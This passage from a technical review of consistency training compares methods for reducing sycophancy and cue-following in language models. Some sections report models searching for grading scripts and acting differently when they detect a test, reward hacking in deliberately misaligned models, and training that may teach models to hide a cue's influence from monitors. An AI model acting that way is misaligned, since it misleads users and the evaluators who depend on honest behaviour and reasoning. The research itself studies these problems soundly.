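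A developer can classify a cue in two ways if it affects two parts of the response. If a user says "I'm a metallurgist," the model should weigh that when deciding what to say about an alloy and obey it when deciding how much to explain. The developer should then write down which part of the response must stay the same and which part may change.

The second step often won't produce a clear answer. For example, a developer may not know how often users who write "my doctor told me" are reporting the advice correctly. In that case, leaving the cue out of the training set is safer than including it just because it is easy to generate. Even then, training against other cues can weaken this cue's effect on the model.

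## Building prompt pairs and deciding what must stay the same

Once a developer has listed the cues to ignore, they can start writing prompt pairs. The two prompts in a pair should differ only in the cue, because training weakens the model's response to whatever differs between them.

### Writing the edit

When adding a cue to a prompt, it is easy to change more than intended. Africa and Mani give two examples of their pairs for BCT and ACT. In the first, the clean prompt asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21. In the cued prompt, the user says it is 14, explains that 14 is the remainder after division, and asks if this is right. The edit adds an opinion and an argument, but also turns a request to calculate into a request to check. In the second pair, a user asks what to do with a small emergency fund, and the cued version adds that they are willing to take significant risks for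 higher returns. The model should address this preference because it bears on the recommendation, even if only to explain why an emergency fund shouldn't be put at risk. BCT would train the model to answer as if the user had never mentioned risk.

Two checks catch most of these problems. The first is to swap each of the other options into the cue. "I think it's B" works with A, C or D, but "It's B, because jet engines use titanium" doesn't, which shows that it contains a claim about the metals. Some irrelevant cues also fail this check, such as a fact about an option's first letter, so someone still has to read the failures. The second check is to read the clean response as a reply to the cued prompt. If it would leave the user's question unanswered, as in the divisor example, it is a bad target.

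The developer should then vary the cue's wording and its position in the prompt. Chua and colleagues varied both, and also used several prompt formats. Position matters because a model may resist a cue mainly where it appeared in training, as Gupta and colleagues found. The training method can also limit where the cue can go. ACT compares activations only over the tokens after the cue, so a cue at the end of the prompt leaves almost nothing to compare. Gupta and colleagues therefore put every training cue before the question.

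Whoever builds the prompt pairs also has to decide how often the cue names the right answer. Suppose a model answers 80% of four-option questions correctly and spreads its mistakes evenly. If the cues name options at random, the model's clean answer matches the cue 25% of the time, the same as chance. If the cues always name a wrong option, the two match only about 7% of the time, and the model could learn to avoid whatever users suggest.

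Random cues prevent that, but they don't correct a wrong training target. In Gupta and colleagues' training set, 239 of the 1,213 cues named the correct answer. On those questions, the model's clean answer disagreed with the cue 144 times for Gemma 2 2B and 114 times for Llama 3.1 8B. BCT therefore trained the model to give a wrong answer in about half of the cases where the user was right. Another option is to use reinforcement learning, balancing right and wrong cues and rewarding correct answers, as Wang and colleagues did.

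The developer should keep some types of cue out of training to test whether the model has learned more than a few phrases. At least one of the excluded types should have a different structure, such as a conversation over several turns when all the training cues are single messages. Gupta and colleagues recommend stating whether "held-out" means new questions or new types of cue, since new types are a much harder test.

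### When the clean response is bad

Consistency training assumes that the clean response is the good one. Han and colleagues assume more generally that the model behaves correctly on one specified prompt in each pair and misbehaves on the other. The good prompt can be the longer one. To train models to mention hazards without a reminder, Han and colleagues put a safety fact in the reference copy's prompt and left it out of the training prompt. The model learned to answer as if it had read the fact. A developer could do the same for a handbook page that the model should know without being shown it, using the prompt that includes the page as the reference.

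Africa and Mani tested what happens when the model's usual behaviour is bad. They fine-tuned open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters to create 108 misaligned models, each with one of four faults. The first was reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in a task's scoring instead of doing the task. The second was emergent misalignment, which is broad misbehaviour that follows training on something narrow, such as risky financial advice. The third was reliance on spurious correlations in restaurant reviews, and the fourth was sycophancy. To produce sycophancy, they trained models on conversations in which users gave correct divisors and the model confirmed them. The models then tended to confirm wrong divisors as well.

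They applied seven consistency methods. Besides BCT and ACT, these included five ways for a model to generate its own training answers:

- picking its most confident response out of three
- picking the best response from several sampling procedures
- keeping only answers that agree across formats
- revising a draft
- scoring its own response and training on it with the score attached

The table shows the average change, in percentage points, in how often each fault appeared. The number in brackets is the share of the 20 runs that improved.

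| Fault | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | −55.2 (100%) | −48.5 (95%) |
| Emergent misalignment | −17.2 (95%) | −17.5 (95%) |
| Spurious correlations | +9.5 (30%) | −13.2 (70%) |
| Sycophancy | +18.8 (10%) | +10.0 (35%) |

Sycophancy increased under both BCT and ACT, but only the increase under ACT was statistically significant. Across all seven methods, sycophancy fell in only 25% of 174 runs, while emergent misalignment fell in 72% of runs and reward hacking in 63%.

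Africa and Mani attribute the difference between their results and those of Irpan and colleagues to the starting models. Irpan and colleagues trained ordinary models, whose responses to clean prompts are usually not sycophantic. Africa and Mani's deliberately sycophantic models often produced sycophantic text even on clean prompts, and training reinforced it. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the clean prompt in the divisor example contains no user answer to agree with. Africa and Mani also describe the sycophantic outputs as following a rigid template of validation and praise, which could appear on any prompt.

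Their broader explanation is that consistency training strengthens stable behaviour and weakens erratic behaviour. They compared the training answers that an 8B and a 70B model produced for the same prompts. For reward hacking, where models tried many different tricks, the answers diverged about ten times as much as for sycophancy.

They also offer a theory for methods that sample $k$ responses and keep the one with the highest score. Let $\eta(s)$ be the probability that a response with score $s$ is misaligned. Selection makes misalignment more common if $\eta$ rises with the score, increasingly so as $k$ grows, and rarer if $\eta$ falls. Suppose 40% of responses are misaligned and the method keeps the highest-scoring of four. If misaligned responses always score higher, the method keeps one unless all four are aligned, so the rate rises to $1 - 0.6^4 \approx 87\%$. If they always score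 lower, the method keeps one only when all four are misaligned, so the rate falls to $0.4^4 \approx 3\%$.

In the experiments, $\eta$ was mostly flat, varying by less than 10 points. Reward hacking fell about as much with $k = 1$, where there is nothing to select. Africa and Mani conclude that the main cause is probably the change in the overall style and content of the training answers. Sycophancy may be an exception. Training on a single unselected answer per prompt changed it by only −0.7 points, while having the model revise its drafts raised it by 7.8. They say a full causal account is still missing. The theory doesn't cover BCT or ACT, which don't select among responses.

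For most developers, the risk depends on when they apply the training. Across the Llama models, consistency training raised sycophancy by 19.8 points in the base versions and left it almost unchanged (−0.2) in the versions already trained to follow instructions. Africa and Mani advise reducing sycophancy by other means first and testing for misalignment again afterwards.

### Keeping only the prompts the model handles well

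Researchers usually filter prompt pairs to avoid training on bad targets. For jailbreak training, Irpan and colleagues kept a pair only if the model refused the harmful request in its plain form and answered it in the jailbroken form. The first condition ensures a good target, and the second removes pairs from which the model has nothing to learn. Between 830 and 1,330 pairs remained, depending on how readily the model refused.

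For factual questions, a similar filter needs an answer key, which removes one of the method's main advantages. A developer without a key could keep only the questions on which several samples agree, but this would also keep questions the model consistently gets wrong. Africa and Mani's results are a reason not to treat stable behaviour as good behaviour.

Filtering by correctness also has a drawback, because it leaves only questions where the model doesn't need the user's hint. Training then doesn't penalize a model for ignoring all hints, even though this would make it less accurate on harder questions. Gupta and colleagues tried a filter that retains some of the useful hints. They kept correct targets, replaced a wrong target with the right answer when the cue contained it, and dropped the other pairs. This mostly weakened BCT's effect on both wrong and right cues, so better targets aren't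 enough to make the model selective.

### Which parts of the response should match

Even with a good pair and a good target, the two responses need not be identical. The table shows what should happen to each part of the reply when a user adds "I think it's B" to the melting-point question.

| Part of the response | Effect the opinion should have |
|---|---|
| Final answer | None: still C, tungsten |
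| Stated confidence | None if users are guessing, and a slight drop if they are often right |
| Explanation | Same facts, perhaps with a reason why titanium is wrong |
| Tone | May change, for example to correct the user tactfully |
| Mention of the opinion | May appear, and helps readers see what influenced the answer |

When a user wrongly suggests titanium, the most helpful reply might be "It's tungsten. Titanium melts at about half that temperature." BCT's target comes from a prompt without that suggestion, so it will rarely include the second sentence. Training on this target penalizes the model for correcting the user, even though the user needs the correction.

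### Matching the rate of an outcome

Imran and colleagues designed RMCT to fix only the part that matters. The developer first chooses a trait, $T$, which is 1 if a response has it and 0 if not. In their experiments, the trait is that the final answer is the option the cue suggests. Training then repeats these steps:

1. Sample 128 responses to the cued prompt and 128 to the clean one.
2. Calculate how often the trait appears in each set, giving the rates $p_{\text{cued}}$ and $p_{\text{ref}}$.
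3. Give each response $i$ to the cued prompt the reward $r_i = -(p_{\text{cued}} - p_{\text{ref}})(T_i - p_{\text{cued}})$.
4. Update the model with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that compares each response's reward with those of the others in its group, plus a penalty for moving too far from a fixed reference model.

In the earlier example, the 40% of responses that pick the cued option each get a reward of −0.21, and the rest each get +0.14. These rewards average to zero, so they only shift the balance between the two kinds of response. If the model overcorrects and picks the cued option less often than it would without the cue, the signs reverse and training makes it pick that option more often.

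RMCT doesn't require a clean prompt, because the target can be the trait's average or lowest rate across several versions of a question, even if none of them is neutral. A developer can also add a reward for mentioning the cue, or score the trait on a scale instead of as yes-or-no, which could cover stated confidence.

Imran and colleagues compared RMCT with BCT on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. In the training cue, the user presented someone else's argument for a wrong option and asked the model not to be biased by it. They tested the models on that cue and five others, using the multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard set of academic questions. They counted how often adding a cue switched the model's answer to the cued option.

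Both methods reduced switching on the training cue, BCT more than RMCT. On the five new cue types, they did equally well with Llama. With GPT-OSS-20B, RMCT reduced the average across the new cues but BCT didn't, mainly because BCT made the model more likely to stand by a wrong answer planted in its own earlier turn. This was the only test cue that used several turns.

Without any cue, the untrained models got only 13% (Llama) and 11% (GPT-OSS) of these questions right, so matching the clean answer usually meant keeping a different wrong answer. The experiment shows that the cues lost influence, but not whether the models became better at deciding when to follow them. With such low confidence in their own answers, they should have followed even a moderately reliable source.

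RMCT needs less data than BCT but more computation. It reduced switching after training on 64 questions, while BCT needed at least 2,000. But RMCT used two prompts per question and generated 128 responses to each prompt, for a total of 16,384 responses. The BCT runs used 4,096 training examples, half of them general instructions.

### Whether the training teaches concealment

Consistency training could teach a model to hide a cue's influence. If the target response never mentions the user's opinion, the model may learn to stop mentioning it but still be swayed by it. Anyone monitoring the model's reasoning would then lose a useful warning sign.

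Imran and colleagues found evidence for this. They looked only at questions where the cue had switched the answer, and counted responses containing any text that would make no sense without the cue. After BCT, both models mentioned the cue much less often, both for the cue used in training and on average across the new cues. A control model trained in the same way on two copies of the clean prompt mentioned the cue about as often as before, so fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the drop.

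Part of the drop could still come from chance, because answers vary from sample to sample. Suppose a cue appears to switch 30 answers, but 5 of them would have changed anyway, and the model mentions the cue in 80% of the 25 switches it caused. The measured rate is 20 out of 30, or 67%. If training cuts the switches caused by the cue to 5 and the model still mentions it in 80% of them, the measured rate falls to 4 out of 10, or 40%. Imran and colleagues acknowledge that their measure includes such random switches. But RMCT reduced switching on the new cues by a similar amount in Llama without a significant fall in mentions, which suggests that BCT did cause some concealment.

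Older models mentioned cues less often, so training had fewer mentions to remove. Chua and colleagues read 1,040 responses that followed a cue and found that GPT-3.5 mentioned a user's suggested answer in only 4% of cases before training, and never after BCT. They judged the difference too small to account for BCT's effect on the answers.

RMCT partly addresses the objection, because its reward depends only on the outcome. Mentions didn't fall significantly on any of the new cues, and for GPT-OSS-20B they rose on average. But that model mentioned the training cue significantly less often. If nearly all the responses that mention a cue also follow it, a reward against following it discourages mentioning it too. Imran and colleagues also cite evidence that rewarding only outputs can still make a model's reasoning look safer than it is.

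### Notices that the model is being tested

A notice such as "This conversation is a safety test" is a hard case because it is true and relevant to the model's situation, yet the developer doesn't want it to affect the model's behaviour. According to *A Framework for Eval Awareness*, a core requirement of an evaluation is that it elicit the behaviour the model would show in real use. If a model behaves well only when it recognizes a test, the results are misleading.

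*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) describes models that searched for grading scripts during tests and reasoned about what the grader wanted. In experiments, removing a model's awareness of the test increased covert harmful behaviour, and adding it reduced that behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model so often said it was being tested.

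The notice is no evidence about melting points, so the model's answer should stay the same. But some actions should change. If a user says that a payment is a test and should go through a dummy account, the model should use the dummy account. The developer only wants to keep constant whether the model lies, cheats or breaks its rules.

BCT is a poor fit here because it would also train the model not to say when it notices a test, and evaluators rely on those statements. Matching the rate of cheating would still let the model make them. Imran and colleagues mention this as a possible use of RMCT but have not yet tried it.

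The developer would also have to choose which prompt in each pair is the reference. Suppose a model cheats on 2% of tasks that carry a notice and 20% of those that don't. Using the prompt with the notice as the reference aims for 2% everywhere, but the model may keep cheating in real use if it recognizes the training prompts as artificial. Using the prompt without the notice would lead the model to cheat on 20% of tests as well. Test results would then reflect how the model behaves in real use, but it would cheat more overall, so other training would have to bring the rate down afterwards. Removing the notice also doesn't guarantee a prompt free of test cues, since the task itself may look like a test.

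*Eval Cooperativeness Mitigates Evaluation Gaming in LLMs* proposes training models to help evaluators form accurate beliefs about how the models behave in real use. One version fine-tunes models on invented documents about such cooperation, and in some settings it closed 70–100% of the gap between test and real-use behaviour. The model can still detect that it is being tested, but it learns a reason not to act differently.

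### Political questions, where neither version is clean

Political prompts can also be paired without a neutral version. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave models matching requests about subjects on opposite sides of politics, such as Obama and Reagan, or gun control and Second Amendment rights. In one example, GPT-5.5 wrote a long critique of Christianity but refused to write a "blanket attack" on Islam and offered narrower criticism. The model should provide as much substance for one side as for the other and frame both equally fairly, even though the texts have to differ because their subjects do.

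Phan and colleagues measured balanced framing and helpfulness separately, because a model that hedges on everything is balanced but unhelpful, while one that adopts whatever slant the prompt invites is helpful but frames the two sides differently. They then used reinforcement learning to train for both. To score framing, a judge model compared each response with a left-leaning and a right-leaning example, and responses midway between the two scored highest. They multiplied this score by a helpfulness score, so an empty but balanced response scored zero. On other prompts, they rewarded helpfulness alone.

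With about 500 prompts of each kind, Qwen3-14B's score for consistent framing rose from 20.9% to 61.5%, and its helpfulness score rose from 51.6% to 95.1%. The best of the other models tested, Grok 4.1 Fast, scored 47.4% and 87.6%. A different judge model did the final scoring, which makes it less likely that Qwen had only learned to produce answers that the training judge scored highly.

The helpfulness score can miss inconsistency because the judge rates each response separately and Phan and colleagues average the ratings. A model that helps one side fully and refuses the other could score the same as one that partly helps both, so the framing score would have to detect the difference. Symmetry can also be the wrong target for factual claims. If a left-wing claim about crime figures is false and its right-wing counterpart is true, or the reverse, the model should hold both to the same standard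 and reach different verdicts.

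## What one-sided training does to cues that are right

The original tests of BCT, ACT, AttCT and RMCT used only cues that named a wrong answer, so they couldn't measure what happens when the user is right. Gupta and colleagues trained two models with all four methods on the same data, then tested them with both correct and wrong cues. Correct cues lost about as much influence as wrong ones.

### Four methods on the same data

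The two models were the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. Each training prompt put a suggested answer, correct about one time in five, before a multiple-choice question. The models had to reply with a single letter and no reasoning. Gupta and colleagues wrote down their predictions before each experiment, and 14 of the 27 outcomes they scored matched those predictions.

Gupta and colleagues measured two rates. Harmful-cue following is how often the model switches from a correct answer to a wrong one named by the cue. For example, the model answers C to the melting-point question on its own but B after "I think it's B". Helpful-cue following is how often the model switches from a wrong answer to the correct one named by the cue. They count a training method as selective if it lowers harmful-cue following by at least 5 percentage points and lowers helpful-cue following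 by no more than half as much.

All four methods made the models follow the trained cue less often when it was wrong. The rate fell from 49% to between 9% (RMCT) and 26% (AttCT) on Gemma, and from 56% to between 4% (RMCT) and 35% (BCT) on Llama. The effect was weaker on five types of cue that were absent from training, such as an earlier answer planted in the conversation. BCT left Llama's average rate for those cues unchanged at 42%.

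RMCT's results on Gemma look better than they are. After training, Gemma answered D to 54% of questions that had no cue, and a model biased toward D won't follow most cues naming other letters. RMCT's lead on Llama didn't depend on such a bias.

### Right and wrong cues on the same questions

The clearest test of selectivity used questions that a model got wrong without a cue, both before and after training. Before the options, Gupta and colleagues added a cue that named either the correct answer or a different wrong answer. The table shows how often the model gave the answer in the cue.

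| Model and method | Correct cue, before and after training | Wrong cue, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, BCT | 62% → 6% | 57% → 5% |
| Gemma, ACT | 66% → 9% | 58% → 4% |
| Gemma, AttCT | 66% → 12% | 59% → 8% |
| Gemma, RMCT | 61% → 11% | 56% → 4% |
| Llama, BCT | 63% → 24% | 57% → 17% |
| Llama, ACT | 66% → 18% | 57% → 15% |
| Llama, AttCT | 66% → 21% | 56% → 17% |
| Llama, RMCT | 58% → 5% | 56% → 5% |

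The starting rates differ slightly between methods because each method leaves a different set of questions wrong. Before training, the two models followed correct cues on these questions only 2 to 10 points more often than wrong ones, so they had no good ability to recognize correct cues for training to destroy. Training changed both models from accepting most cues to rejecting most of them.

In a second comparison, across all questions and cue positions, helpful-cue following fell by 1.10 to 1.36 points for every point that harmful-cue following fell, far above the limit of 0.5 for a selective method. Llama BCT had a ratio of 3.55, but only because it lowered harmful-cue following by so little (4 points).

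The ratio can be above 1 even when training reduces the following of correct and wrong cues by the same proportion, because the models followed correct cues more often to begin with. This is partly because correct cues are tested on questions the models get wrong, where they tend to be less sure. If a model follows 80% of correct cues and 60% of wrong ones, and training halves both rates, the falls are 40 and 30 points and the ratio is 1.33. When each fall is measured as a proportion of its starting rate, the ratios were between 0.84 and 1.06, again apart from Llama BCT, so the two kinds of cue lost about the same share of their influence.

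### Why the objective produces this

A model can minimize all four training objectives by ignoring every cue, so none of them encourages it to keep following correct cues. The data didn't encourage this either, because about 80% of the cues were wrong, which made following a cue slightly less accurate than guessing at random among four options. Adding more correct cues would make the data more realistic, but BCT would still train the model to give the answer it gave without the cue.

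*Hearing is Believing?* (2026) gives a similar explanation for models that take audio input. It argues that supervised fine-tuning reduces sycophancy by weakening the model's general tendency to adopt what users say, and that accepting a valid correction depends on the same tendency.

Internal evidence from Gupta and colleagues fits this account. Earlier work had identified a small circuit of attention heads through which a cue influences these models' answers. "Reader" heads attend from the answer position to the letter in the cue, and "writer" heads carry much of the cue's effect on the answer. To test whether the trained models still used this circuit, Gupta and colleagues took errors that a cue had caused and replaced these heads' activations with their values from the same prompt without the cue. This corrected 60% to 91% of the cue-caused errors that remained after training, compared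 with 82% in the untrained Gemma and 65% in the untrained Llama. Replacing the activations of random heads in the same layers corrected at most 12%.

They also copied the trained attention weights into the original model, one block of layers at a time. For ACT and AttCT, copying either of the two blocks before the circuit reproduced about half to three quarters of the improvement, while copying the layers after it reproduced at most 8%. Training seems to reduce how strongly the cue affects the answer while leaving the circuit in place. If the circuit carries the suggested letter whether or not it is right, weakening the circuit's effect would weaken both correct and wrong cues. Editing activations directly can have the same drawback. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) cites an analysis in which a direction in a model's activations associated with sycophancy also suppressed agreement with users who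 were right.

### Cues that come after the options

Most of the training effect disappeared when the cue came later in the prompt. The table shows the percentage by which each method reduced harmful-cue following at four positions. A negative number means the model followed wrong cues more often than before training.

| Model and method | Before the question (as in training) | Just before the options | Just after the options | End of the prompt |
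|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, BCT | 95 | 89 | 40 | 18 |
| Gemma, ACT | 92 | 79 | 13 | 9 |
| Gemma, AttCT | 91 | 78 | 6 | 3 |
| Gemma, RMCT | 92 | 92 | 54 | 38 |
| Llama, BCT | 72 | 46 | −15 | −21 |
| Llama, ACT | 93 | 70 | 10 | 7 |
| Llama, AttCT | 92 | 67 | 7 | 5 |
| Llama, RMCT | 97 | 92 | 75 | 62 |

Gemma followed wrong cues at the end of the prompt 88% of the time before BCT and about 72% of the time after it. This is a serious weakness, because people often paste in a question and then add what they think.

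Late cues are stronger on average, which might explain the pattern. Gupta and colleagues checked this by comparing only early and late cues that the untrained model had followed at similar rates. ACT on Llama still removed 82% of harmful-cue following when the cue came before the options and 17% when it came after them. For cues before the options, the methods generally worked about as well on phrases that were absent from training. The models had learned to discount suggestions in a particular part of the prompt, across many phrasings.

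Llama RMCT was the only clear exception. Gemma RMCT also appears to be an exception, but much of that comes from its tendency to answer D. Under a stricter count that adjusts for this tendency, it removed only 18% of harmful-cue following when the cue came just after the options and 10% when it came at the end.

### Attempts to repair the training data

Gupta and colleagues tried four changes to BCT and ran a control that trained the model on its own answers to prompts without cues. The table gives the results for Gemma, with falls in percentage points. A selective method would have a ratio of 0.5 or less.

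| Training | Fall in helpful-cue following | Fall in harmful-cue following | Ratio | Harmful-cue following removed at the end of the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BCT | 38.4 | 30.4 | 1.26 | 18% |
| Bayes-BCT, r = 0.5 | 30.8 | 23.4 | 1.32 | 11% |
| Bayes-BCT, r = 0.8 | 27.6 | 19.1 | 1.45 | 8% |
| Gold-gated BCT | 24.3 | 22.9 | 1.06 | 4% |
| Position-diverse BCT | 66.8 | 53.4 | 1.25 | 93% |
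| Response-only BCT | 65.2 | 56.5 | 1.15 | 85% |
| Control without cues | 16.9 | 16.2 | 1.05 | Not reported |

Bayes-BCT puts the likelihood ratio into the training targets. It treats the cue as coming from a source of reliability $r$ and samples the target answer $a$ from

$$p(a \mid q, c) \propto p_0(a \mid q)\, P(c \mid a)$$

Here $p_0(a \mid q)$ is the original model's probability for $a$ without the cue. $P(c \mid a)$ is $r$ if the cue $c$ names $a$, and $(1-r)/(K-1)$ if it names another of the $K$ options. Suppose the model gives A a probability of 0.6 and the other three options 0.133 each, and the cue names B. With $r = 0.8$, the probability of B rises to 0.65, so about two thirds of the sampled targets would be B.

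In principle, this could make the model selective. A model is usually more confident when it is right, so the formula should let it keep more of its correct answers and give up more of its wrong ones. But the same $r$ applies to every cue, and both values tested were far too high for training data in which only 20% of the cues were correct. Many targets therefore taught the model to follow wrong suggestions. On Llama, Bayes-BCT with $r = 0.8$ raised harmful-cue following by 5 points.

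Gold-gated BCT, the filter described earlier, uses an answer key to remove wrong targets. Its ratio of 1.06 is lower than that of ordinary BCT but still about twice the limit. A likely reason is that the same phrases introduce correct and incorrect suggestions, so the model can tell them apart only if it already has some idea of the answer.

Gemma showed a small sign of selectivity. On questions it got wrong without a cue, the trained model followed correct cues 21% of the time, down from 61% before training, and wrong cues 11% of the time, down from 58%. It therefore followed correct cues about twice as often as wrong ones, but it no longer followed most correct cues.

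Position-diverse BCT places the training cue at any of the four positions. On Gemma, this largely solved the position problem, but it also spread the drop in following correct cues to every position. On Llama, it turned a 21% increase in following harmful cues at the end of the prompt into a 55% reduction, but for harmful cues before the question, it shrank the reduction from 72% to 38%.

Response-only BCT trains the model only on its answer, whereas ordinary BCT also trains it to predict the prompt, which made up most of the training signal. Response-only BCT worked better at late positions and on new types of cue, but it also used a learning rate ten times higher and no general instruction data, so leaving the prompt out of the training signal may not fully explain the improvement. It still trained the model to give the answers it gave without the cue, and the model's use of helpful cues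 still fell more than its use of harmful ones.

The control complicates all of these comparisons. On Gemma, training on the model's own answers without any cues reduced harmful-cue following about half as much as BCT did, so part of what looks like learned resistance comes from fine-tuning itself. On Llama, the same control made the model follow cues more.

These experiments cover two small models answering without reasoning, and only one type of training cue. BCT and RMCT were designed for models that reason before answering, which gives a model more opportunity to check a hint. The methods also used different settings, so their ranking is uncertain. Gupta and colleagues correctly predicted that every method would make the models follow helpful cues less often. They hadn't planned the same-question comparison or the ratios for the four main methods, so those results are more tentative.

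### A method that kept more valid corrections

In *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025), Beigi, Shen and colleagues tested three models of about 7 billion parameters (Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5). They took 1,000 questions that a model had answered wrongly and added "I think the answer is [correct answer], I am not sure". After supervised fine-tuning on synthetic anti-sycophancy data like that of Wei and colleagues, the models accepted only 27.4% to 46.7% of these corrections.

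Their own method, SMART, uses reinforcement learning to improve the model's reasoning. A tree search first generates many lines of reasoning, exploring more branches where the model is uncertain. Each step then earns a reward for reducing the entropy of the model's answer. A step that moves the model from 50–50 between two answers to 90–10 cuts the entropy from 1 bit to 0.47, for a reward of 0.53 before normalization. Entropy would also fall if the model became sure of a wrong answer, so training needs a separate reward for a correct final answer.

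The table compares SMART with three alternatives on Mistral and Qwen2.5. One alternative is GRPO, the reinforcement-learning algorithm that RMCT also uses. In this comparison, its reward depends only on the final answer.

| Method | Correct answers despite the user's error, Mistral / Qwen2.5 | Valid corrections accepted, Mistral / Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt to think step by step, no training | 9.3% / 7.5% | 60.9% / 73.3% |
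| Fine-tuning on anti-sycophancy data | 23.8% / 21.6% | 27.4% / 46.7% |
| GRPO | 31.4% / 37.0% | 35.9% / 50.2% |
| SMART | 42.6% / 50.3% | 64.8% / 79.6% |

The untrained models accepted most corrections but also accepted users' errors. SMART did better than fine-tuning on both measures, so a general tendency to agree or disagree can't explain its advantage. Reinforcement learning alone doesn't explain it either, since GRPO accepted far fewer corrections.

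Beigi and colleagues attribute SMART's high acceptance rate to better critical reasoning. That is plausible, but they didn't try wrong suggestions on the same 1,000 questions, so we can't tell how much of the rate came from judging the suggestion and how much from deferring when the model was unsure.

### Two larger reasoning models

In *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets*, Tang and Khanna (2026) studied QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (R1 below), which write out their reasoning before answering. In most of the training prompts, a system prompt told the model to agree with the user, who then gave a wrong answer. Tang and Khanna kept only cases where the model answered correctly without this pressure but gave the user's wrong answer under it.

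Tang and Khanna tested a method called counterfactual distillation, which trains the model to respond to a pressured prompt with the reasoning and answer it gave to a neutral one. This is essentially BCT with a different pair of prompts. It nearly eliminated false answers under pressure, but the models also began to ignore legitimate parts of the prompt, which Tang and Khanna call "context blindness". For instance, the models stopped following instructions in the system prompt to keep secrets.

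To prevent this, Tang and Khanna developed pressure-aware counterfactual training (PACT). It adds a short passage to the target reasoning in which the model notes the pressure and decides to answer on the merits. It also trains the model on ordinary system prompts, using the original model's responses as targets.

| Measure | QwQ: original / distillation / PACT | R1: original / distillation / PACT |
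|---|---|---|
| False answers under pressure | 66.6% / 0.7% / 1.0% | 50.4% / 2.5% / 2.5% |
| System-prompt rules followed | 94.2% / 74.8% / 93.6% | 82.4% / 54.8% / 81.4% |
| Secrets kept, out of 30 | 27 / 2 / 28 | 28 / 2 / 25 |
| Agreement with a correct user | 91.5% / 76.3% / 77.0% | 88.9% / 50.0% / 52.8% |

PACT restored almost everything except agreement with correct users. A model can therefore read a suggestion, mention it in its reasoning and still give it little weight. The test of correct suggestions used the system prompt that tells the model to agree, so some of the original agreement came from that instruction.

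Most of the loss came from questions that the models couldn't answer alone. On these, PACT cut agreement with correct suggestions from 82% to 30% for QwQ and from 81% to 25% for R1. It also cut acceptance of false suggestions on these questions, from 58% to 4% for QwQ and from 45% to 2% for R1.

Tang and Khanna say the models can't distinguish correct from false suggestions on these questions. But in their figures, the original models accepted correct suggestions much more often than false ones, which suggests they could distinguish them to some extent. Part of the difference may come from the models sometimes finding the correct answer themselves.

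### Whether a model should follow a lucky guess

A defender of consistency training could reply that none of this is a fault. If a user writes "I think it's C" without giving a reason, and C is correct, the user may have been lucky. Keeping the model's own answer is then a sensible policy, even though it loses a point on the test. Tang and Khanna take a similar position. They describe deference as a policy question when the model has no belief of its own.

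This reply works well for the same-question results from Gupta and colleagues, where the untrained models accepted correct and wrong suggestions at similar rates. Ignoring suggestions was also the right policy in the study's training data. The reply also applies to much of the loss on questions that QwQ and R1 couldn't answer.

It doesn't justify ignoring bare suggestions in general, because a user who gives no reason may still be more reliable than the model. Gemma, for example, answered only about 45% of the test questions correctly without a cue. None of the three studies told the models how reliable the user was, so the results can't show whether a trained model would give more weight to a reliable source. In the test by Beigi and colleagues, the corrections came with "I am not sure", which gave the models some reason for caution. But models trained with SMART accepted most of the corrections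 and still resisted more errors than models trained with the other methods, so resisting errors didn't require rejecting corrections.

The reply also doesn't explain several other results. Most of the trained models ignored a guess at the beginning of a prompt but followed it at the end, though its position doesn't make it any better supported. The instructions and secrets that QwQ and R1 disregarded after distillation weren't guesses. On questions R1 answered correctly without a suggestion, its agreement with a user who gave the same answer fell from 96% to 77% after PACT. Some of that drop may be random variation between samples, but R1 didn't need to rely on the user's guess to agree on those questions.

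The defence is weakest for a model that has learned to discount whatever users add, because it would also ignore good reasons. Gupta and colleagues cite earlier work in which training a model only to resist persuasion made it worse at accepting useful persuasion. Testing with suggestions that lack evidence can't show whether consistency training also makes a model worse at accepting evidence. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) included feedback with genuine evidence and found that reducing unsupported answer changes often reduced justified ones too.

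## Whether resisting pressure can be separated from updating on evidence

In principle, a model could ignore every unsupported opinion and still change its answer for every good reason. In *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026), these are two separate conditions. Let $\pi(\cdot \mid P, C, Q)$ be the model's distribution of answers to a question $Q$, given some context $C$ and pressure $P$. The model is pressure-independent if the pressure makes no difference, and evidence-responsive if a change of context does:

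$$\pi(\cdot \mid P, C, Q) = \pi(\cdot \mid \emptyset, C, Q) \qquad\qquad \pi(\cdot \mid P, C, Q) \neq \pi(\cdot \mid P, C', Q)$$

A model that reads only the question and ignores the rest of the prompt is pressure-independent but not evidence-responsive. Evidence-responsiveness is a weak requirement, since a model that read a handbook and then moved away from the handbook's answer would also meet it. The definitions still allow a model to be both pressure-independent and evidence-responsive. Whether training can produce such a model depends on how differently current models already treat pressure and evidence.

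### A test with two kinds of follow-up

In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues asked models a question and then sent a follow-up message. The pressure message was "I think the answer is [a wrong answer]. Are you sure?" The evidence message was "Here is a reference note", followed by text that supported the correct answer. Another version introduced the same text with "I think", so it appeared to be the user's own claim.

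They define unsupported yielding as the share of initially correct answers that become wrong after pressure, and rational updating as the share of initially wrong answers that become correct after evidence. The questions came from four datasets: TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), PopQA (facts about obscure subjects), EX-FEVER (true-or-false claims) and AQuA (mathematical word problems). The evidence was Wikipedia text for the first two, a written explanation for EX-FEVER and a worked solution for AQuA. The table gives each model's average percentages before any training.

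| Model | Yielding to pressure | Updating on a reference note | Updating on the user's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.5 | 60.7 | 53.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 73.6 | 64.1 | 55.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.9 | 59.8 | 44.7 |
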